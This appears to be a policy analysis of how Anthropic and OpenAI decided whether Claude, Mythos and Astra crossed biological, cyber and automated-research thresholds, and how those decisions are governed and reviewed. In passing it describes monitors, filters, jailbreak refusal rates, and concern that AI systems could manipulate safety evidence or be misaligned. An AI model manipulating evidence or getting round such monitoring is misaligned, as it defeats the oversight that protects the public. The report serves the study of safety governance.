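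Very large values of *M* cause a different problem. If a missed crossing were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer would need safeguards even when the probability of a crossing was only 0.01%, and it's hard to see how any current test could establish a probability that low. A developer that took such an estimate of *M* literally would never rule out a crossing. It would do better to reduce the burden of its safeguards enough to leave them on, which is roughly what happened with the first precautionary classification.

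### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing to classify its next model before it had that model to test. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections, but it had improved on some related tasks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to give its next, most advanced model those protections even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

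In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections. Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but had not concluded that it had. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, showed more modest gains that did not bring it near the threshold, so Anthropic did not apply the same protections to it.

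The new protections included separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. The filters blocked some legitimate requests and required what Anthropic called moderate extra computation. Building the protections early had made a false alarm less burdensome, so caution made sense even at a lower probability that the model had crossed the threshold.

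Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. Just over a year later, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, the very similar threshold it now uses. By then it was treating Mythos 5 as above CB-1 by default, and would have needed compelling evidence to do otherwise. It also allows itself to give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place.

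Applying safeguards as a precaution is sensible as long as they continue to impose little burden. But nobody finds out whether they were necessary, so Anthropic can't use these cases to learn how accurate its assessors are.

### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's later models

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

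The test results were mixed. On virology questions with images, the model did no better than its predecessors. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it set a new high score but still scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

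The model's clearest advantage was in finding and combining obscure sources. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required extensive searching. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but they also found that it made errors that could set back a moderately experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

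OpenAI was cautious because its previous models had already been close to High, and although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor", several together could take a model over the threshold. This argument addresses a weakness of comparing each model only with the one before it. But it doesn't identify which model crossed the threshold, and a developer could use it to classify almost any new model as High. Those drawbacks were probably acceptable for a company that already had safeguards to deploy.

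*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision to other developers as good practice. OpenAI used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking. It later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology and cybersecurity, the first of its Instant models to be treated this way.

The question was still open when OpenAI released Astra, more than a year after ChatGPT agent. Astra passed the alert threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three were saturated. It said that further trials in real laboratories might change its conclusion. On one test, the result depended on how the company counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of 60 questions on tacit knowledge correctly, below the alert threshold of 80%. OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, because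 the model might know what it declined to say, and that score was 90%. Counting refusals this way almost certainly overstates the model's ability, but counting them as failures would let safety training lower the model's classification.

The results gave clearer evidence that Astra had not crossed the Critical threshold in biology. On a test of predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against an alert threshold of 0.60. On another, about which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI had consulted 14 outside experts about these alert thresholds, but it described them as preliminary and admitted that it was difficult to know where to set them. The wide margins make the conclusion more convincing only if the alert thresholds are roughly right.

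OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications changed faster. ChatGPT agent was about as capable as o3 in this area and stayed below the High threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, the company could no longer rule out the Critical threshold.

### The Mythos models and CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but close to it. Besides the rice exercise, in which generalist biologists did unexpectedly well, Anthropic cited two pieces of evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold. Several red-teamers said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. And on the test of whether virus shells would assemble, Mythos 5 still performed well when Anthropic gave it potentially misleading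 training data, while earlier models got worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Anthropic's red-teamers found the model's judgement poor in other ways. Mythos 5 tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans despite flaws it had noticed. It also overlooked how errors build up over a long project. These failures seem more relevant to a weapons programme than success on one prediction task, so they support Anthropic's conclusion.

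The conclusion also depends on how much expertise a model has to replace. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could not substitute for *most* forms of world-class expertise, but thought that substitution "may now be possible in a few areas". The definition of CB-2 describes a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists. If a team lacked only one expert, and that person worked in one of the few areas where Mythos 5 was good enough, the model might meet the definition. Anthropic could plausibly reply that designing and deploying a new weapon takes several kinds of rare expertise, but the definition is unclear about how many of them a model must replace.

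If a developer weighs the harm of missing a dangerous model against the harm of a false alarm, it should usually classify a model near the threshold as above it. Such a model must have well over a 2% chance of being above the threshold, and a new biological weapon could do much more than 50 times the harm of a false alarm. Anthropic instead gave its best estimate of the model's ability and used safeguards to deal with the uncertainty. It added filters to Fable 5 and planned to give vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. This approach keeps the classification informative, because "above CB-2" would still mean that Anthropic believed the model had crossed the threshold. But it lets the company choose which precautions to take for models below the threshold.

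The difference may matter most if someone steals the weights, because they could then run the model without the public version's filters. Anthropic kept its existing security standard and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, though it did not think such states were prioritising this. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low but significantly uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model.

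Anthropic later gave Mythos 5.1, a modest improvement on Mythos 5, the same classification. OpenAI had treated a series of modest improvements as a reason to move ChatGPT agent above a threshold. The two cases concern different levels of danger, so Anthropic didn't have to do the same. But when a model improves on one that was already near the threshold, the developer should explain whether the small gains are reason enough to move it above.

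### Astra

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model can reach this threshold either by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are those their makers have strengthened against attack.

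OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, moved its testing to isolated environments and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The article adds that this might be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

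OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI says they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the same precautionary principle to a single task, and it works partly because a short pause causes little disruption.

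It's less clear how OpenAI's response fitted its framework. OpenAI paused some work and let the rest continue under the new controls, although its rule for Critical models was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One could argue that the rule didn't yet apply, because OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls met the requirement to specify safeguards. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it expected to update it before any model got this far. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, so it had to work out what a Critical model needed while deciding whether Astra was one.

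The first of the further tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tried. But the score was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the flaws were old enough that they could have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

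OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control of the target program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorized those, so this version gave better evidence that it could do new work.

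Starting from known flaws is still easier than the task the threshold describes. In the expert-led tests, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 assistant agents.

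Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Without this check, OpenAI would have counted a success against a weaker target. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into a higher level of control.

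Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, so the model may have had fewer resources than in OpenAI's own tests. Irregular and OpenAI may also have meant different things by "hardened".

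On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. There was strong evidence that Astra could attack two hardened systems without help, and it had succeeded against many weaker ones. OpenAI had to judge whether this showed that Astra could attack "many" hardened systems, and it could have defended staying at "cannot rule out" for longer. Either way, it would have needed much the same safeguards, because failing to recognise that a model had crossed the threshold could do so much harm.

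OpenAI had already restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical finding. It could release the model so soon because it had spent almost four weeks preparing safeguards while the classification was open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released. In tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring were meant to catch requests that the model didn't refuse.

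At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to be more disruptive than it ultimately wanted, including for work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own systems. A correct classification can therefore leave defenders without a useful tool.

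## The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI could settle whether Astra had crossed its cyber threshold by giving the model harder targets. Anthropic has had much more trouble judging its own threshold for automated AI research, because its models have become too capable for most of the tests to be informative. During 2026, the company came to rely on a staff survey, then on trends in its own rate of progress, and by November on a forecast.

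### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples. For now, it tests models only on AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than the other fields.

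Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can reach a finding in two ways. It may determine that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or it may find a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
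- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two, one for full automation of entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. On 2 April 2026, it revised how it puts the threshold into practice. It called the changes mostly clarifications, though some were substantive.

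In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Its reason was that a steady trend might continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. The timing looks convenient, because the change made the threshold harder to meet just as Anthropic was approaching it, but the company still declared the threshold met four months later.

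### What has to double

The current wording distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, the computation used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means achieving that gain in one year.

If computation still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally. If experimental computing stays fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling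 progress takes nine times the labour.

The table combines Cotra's model with Anthropic's example.

| Speedup in researchers' work | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

This explains how overall progress could have less than doubled when Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain in April. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that by October, staff voting by emoji in informal polls estimated a speedup of about 12 times from the best internal model. On this account, that would be just enough to double overall progress. Cotra thinks the required speedup is now closer to ten times than nine, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

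METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that the increase almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company (grade L4). The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

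Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

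In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that took account of expected corrections, agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. However, METR did not think Anthropic's published evidence was enough to show this.

The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. Even 16 honest answers in this category could not have shown whether the probability was above or below the 2% limit in the earlier example. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff give any percentage.

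METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation, although the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure. In addition, Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, their mistakes would have gone uncorrected, biasing the result toward lower risk even if every correction Anthropic made was right.

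The survey's wording may also have encouraged staff to underrate the model, because one table covered abilities that an L4 would have "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this minor and was more concerned that staff might not be able to answer accurately at all. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of such self-reports.

Anthropic also privately gave METR benchmark trends, examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this evidence meaningful but insufficient. It was convinced partly by its own tests, and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That public use is good evidence that Anthropic's classification was right, but a developer does not have such evidence when it decides whether to release a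 model.

METR's other main criticism was that ruling out full automation does not rule out dangerous acceleration. Progress might become much faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if the company still needed its researchers to choose the direction of the work. A survey about replacing a junior employee could easily miss this acceleration, which is a good reason to have a separate test based on the pace of progress.

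### From testing the model to checking the company

METR's own tests were also becoming less useful. One of its main measures is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks METR had when it tested Mythos Preview took people 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in that range unstable, so it gave no precise estimates above 16 hours.

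METR found no upper limit in its tests of Mythos 5, but it saw the model make poor choices in an open-ended research task, including about which measures of success to focus on. Such weaknesses matter for automating research, but they are harder to score than whether a model finishes a piece of software.

When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on trends in earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. This kind of assessment can find errors in a company's reasoning, but is less likely to uncover an ability the company missed.

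### The August report and the factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

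Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. But Zinner reports that the company also thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. If so, AI's contribution could have become large enough to matter for the threshold without a visible jump in the trend.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

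METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

"Less than a factor of 2" was technically consistent with the estimate of 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The uncertainty in the estimate was also much larger than the 0.03 separating it from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right. Anthropic believed the figure was probably too high, which was a reason to explain the doubt, but the public also needed the number.

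Anthropic's rule for inconclusive evidence had also changed substantially. The 2025 policy required a result "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would hardly have qualified. Under the current policy, this threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is.

### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal records, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

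The main public evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks, based on one designed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

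Data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that anyone who saw only the public models could explain the rise as a single jump when the first Mythos model arrived. The internal models made this explanation much harder to defend, so an outsider watching public releases could have missed the acceleration for months.

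METR's doubling differs slightly from the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which compares the new pace with the fastest earlier one. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. Suppose the index normally rose 10 points a year but had once risen 12 points a year over three model generations. A new pace of 20 points a year would be double the normal rate but only about 1.7 times the fastest earlier one, so it would not count as a doubling under Anthropic's policy.

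The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and a fifth of the increase would have happened without AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. For AI to double the pace while accounting for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have to progress about 2.7 times as fast as before. That figure is within METR's range of uncertainty but well above its central estimate.

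Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording gives this view some support, since it requires only an expected doubling and a plausible role for AI. But the published figures are weaker evidence of an *observed* doubling than METR's headline result suggests.

The public can't check how much the unpublished evidence would change this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it contained confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's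 work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could cause the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the same reason will probably apply to every future decision about this threshold, because the best evidence that a company's research is accelerating will often include details of how the company sped it up.

### The November determination

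Anthropic first told prospective shareholders about the threshold while the METR study was still under way. In its share-offering document of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it disclosed that it had identified such an acceleration late before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold.

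A day before that declaration, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff.

Both statements can be true because Mythos 5.2 may be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers but still help them produce its successors much faster. Anthropic can measure this acceleration only across a series of models, and the policy allows it to include models it expects but has not yet built. Anthropic based the November finding on those expectations and on its overall rate of progress.

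Anthropic argues for using forecasts because much of the available evidence lags behind the research. If an advance takes six months to show up in a finished model's scores, then at double the usual pace the company would make a year's worth of ordinary progress before the scores reflected it. Waiting for a clear trend would leave little time to prepare safeguards, especially if research was still speeding up.

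A forecast is also much harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The setting may also have affected the decision. A company selling shares can face lawsuits for omitting an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to prefer an early warning. In a safety report, declaring that a model has crossed a threshold mainly creates more work for the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered, but it is a reason not to treat the date of the declaration as the date when the acceleration became dangerous.

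### What follows from the finding

A developer can respond to a dangerous chemical or biological ability by filtering a model's answers or withholding the model. Neither does much to slow a company whose own research is accelerating, because its staff and AI systems could keep working at the same pace even if the public never got access to Mythos 5.2.

The finding also makes comparisons with the previous model less reassuring. Even if each new model is only a modest improvement on the last, progress over a year doubles if such models arrive twice as often. A developer that classifies each model separately also needs to track the rate of improvement over time.

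The policy is unclear about which model, if any, a company-level finding applies to. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and its rule on outside review of heavily redacted risk reports depends on that label. If the threshold is met but no particular model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that the rule does not yet apply. This would be a narrow reading, since Anthropic says the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its own power to request a review of the August report.

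Anthropic's own planned measures at this threshold leave less room for that argument. Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious security research aimed at stopping the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems;
- test its models systematically for misaligned behaviour;
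- make its own staff better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined; and
- publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert party.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Under that standard, a company would need a strong argument that even states could not use or steal its models to cause catastrophe, and that employees with the highest access could not misuse them. The company would also have to show that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants analyses at this stage to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because those systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety case.

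Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it could make the strong argument or had lost its lead. But such evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

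In the amended filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and what the finding meant, and promised further reports. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 and should discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the industry standard.

### The search for another measure

The measurement problem has continued since the announcement. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

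Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI systems.

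On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss trend in response. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss at all. Someone would also have to decide which loss was too low to be safe, which can't be determined from the loss figures alone.

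## Who makes the decision inside a company and who checks it

Anthropic's policy leaves it to the company to determine whether AI has begun to accelerate research dramatically, and the decision usually falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In-house experts first assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then review the draft and the comments, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it.

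The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the internal comments and the decision after it has been made. Their approval of the report is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring extra approval for this argument is sensible, because a company can nearly always point to a rival doing something similar. But a finding that a model falls just below a threshold can be equally convenient for the company, and the policy doesn't require a board vote on a close call like the one on Mythos 5.

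OpenAI puts test results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then uses the Safeguards Report to judge whether the planned protections are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

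This gives OpenAI one advantage over Anthropic. At OpenAI, an executive who wants to release a model can reject the recommended safeguards, but someone else makes the finding that led to them. At Anthropic, the same two people approve the assessment and the plans that depend on it. OpenAI's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the members of its group are also company leaders and may have their own products to launch.

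Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify who signs off on the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether those people also run the product or who could overrule them. Meta does name the two officials who assign a model's risk level.

The companies also decide how much of this to publish. Anthropic may redact parts of a risk report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but may redact or summarise them.

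### When the decision comes

OpenAI tests every covered model before release. Its testing also covers AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the state of the art. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during training, OpenAI picks an intermediate version to test. Google DeepMind does its full assessment before a model's first external release.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a separate schedule from its model releases. Once it determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next risk report also includes a review of the decision to start using the model. The public explanation can therefore come a month or more after Anthropic starts using the model.

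This delay is most serious for automated research, where a model can speed up dangerous work without reaching a customer. METR argued in a January 2025 article that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risks, because models can be dangerous before then.

A late decision also comes under more pressure. Suppose testers decide one week before a launch that they need a six-week uplift trial. The trial would delay the launch by five weeks, after the company has paid for the training and perhaps promised the product to customers. If the testers had asked two months earlier, the trial would have delayed nothing. Testers need much more courage to ask for the trial in the last week, even though the scientific case for it is the same.

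Testing early has a drawback too, because the model isn't finished, and further training or better tools could take it over a threshold after the testers have ruled that out. Developers therefore need an early test to leave time for safeguards and a late one to check that the first result still holds. Periodic reports like Anthropic's ease some of the pressure because no single launch depends on them, but they can easily come too late to stop a launch.

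### The conflict of interest and the internal remedies

A chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, so one who signs off on a classification has a financial reason to prefer a particular answer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has too many roles. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it, so an employee who thinks the officer has interpreted a threshold too leniently could end up reporting that concern to the same officer.

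Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its safety policy. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the choices must include a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not the company has found them justified. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns, and promises to investigate reports and correct any breaches it confirms.

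Separating duties, so that the people who build a model don't test it or approve its release, would deal with the conflict earlier. Anthropic's policy assigns the assessment to "internal subject matter experts" but doesn't specify whom they should report to. Complete separation could make the tests worse, because the people who trained a model often know best how to elicit its abilities. As a reasonable compromise, developers could help with elicitation while someone with no stake in the launch decided the testers' pay and promotion.

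Testers who disagree with a classification also need a way to get their objection to the people who decide. Anthropic comes fairly close to allowing for written dissent, since the internal comments go to the chief executive with the report and later to the board and the Trust. The comments would have more influence if the board saw them before the approval. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. None of these rules requires either company to publish a dissent.

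As an unusual internal check, Anthropic shares its unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, so many people can notice if the public version leaves out something important. This is probably better at catching misleading redactions than a wrong classification, because most of those employees won't have run the tests.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that both officials had signed a risk report and still not consider whether the officials were right.

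### What METR sees and what companies can remove

METR has done much of the published outside review, and companies don't pay it for the work. It is funded mainly by donations, which it cannot accept from employees of the leading AI companies. Its donors include the UK government's AI Security Institute. AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens for running their models. But METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a company would have more influence over it by withholding access to its models than by withholding free tokens.

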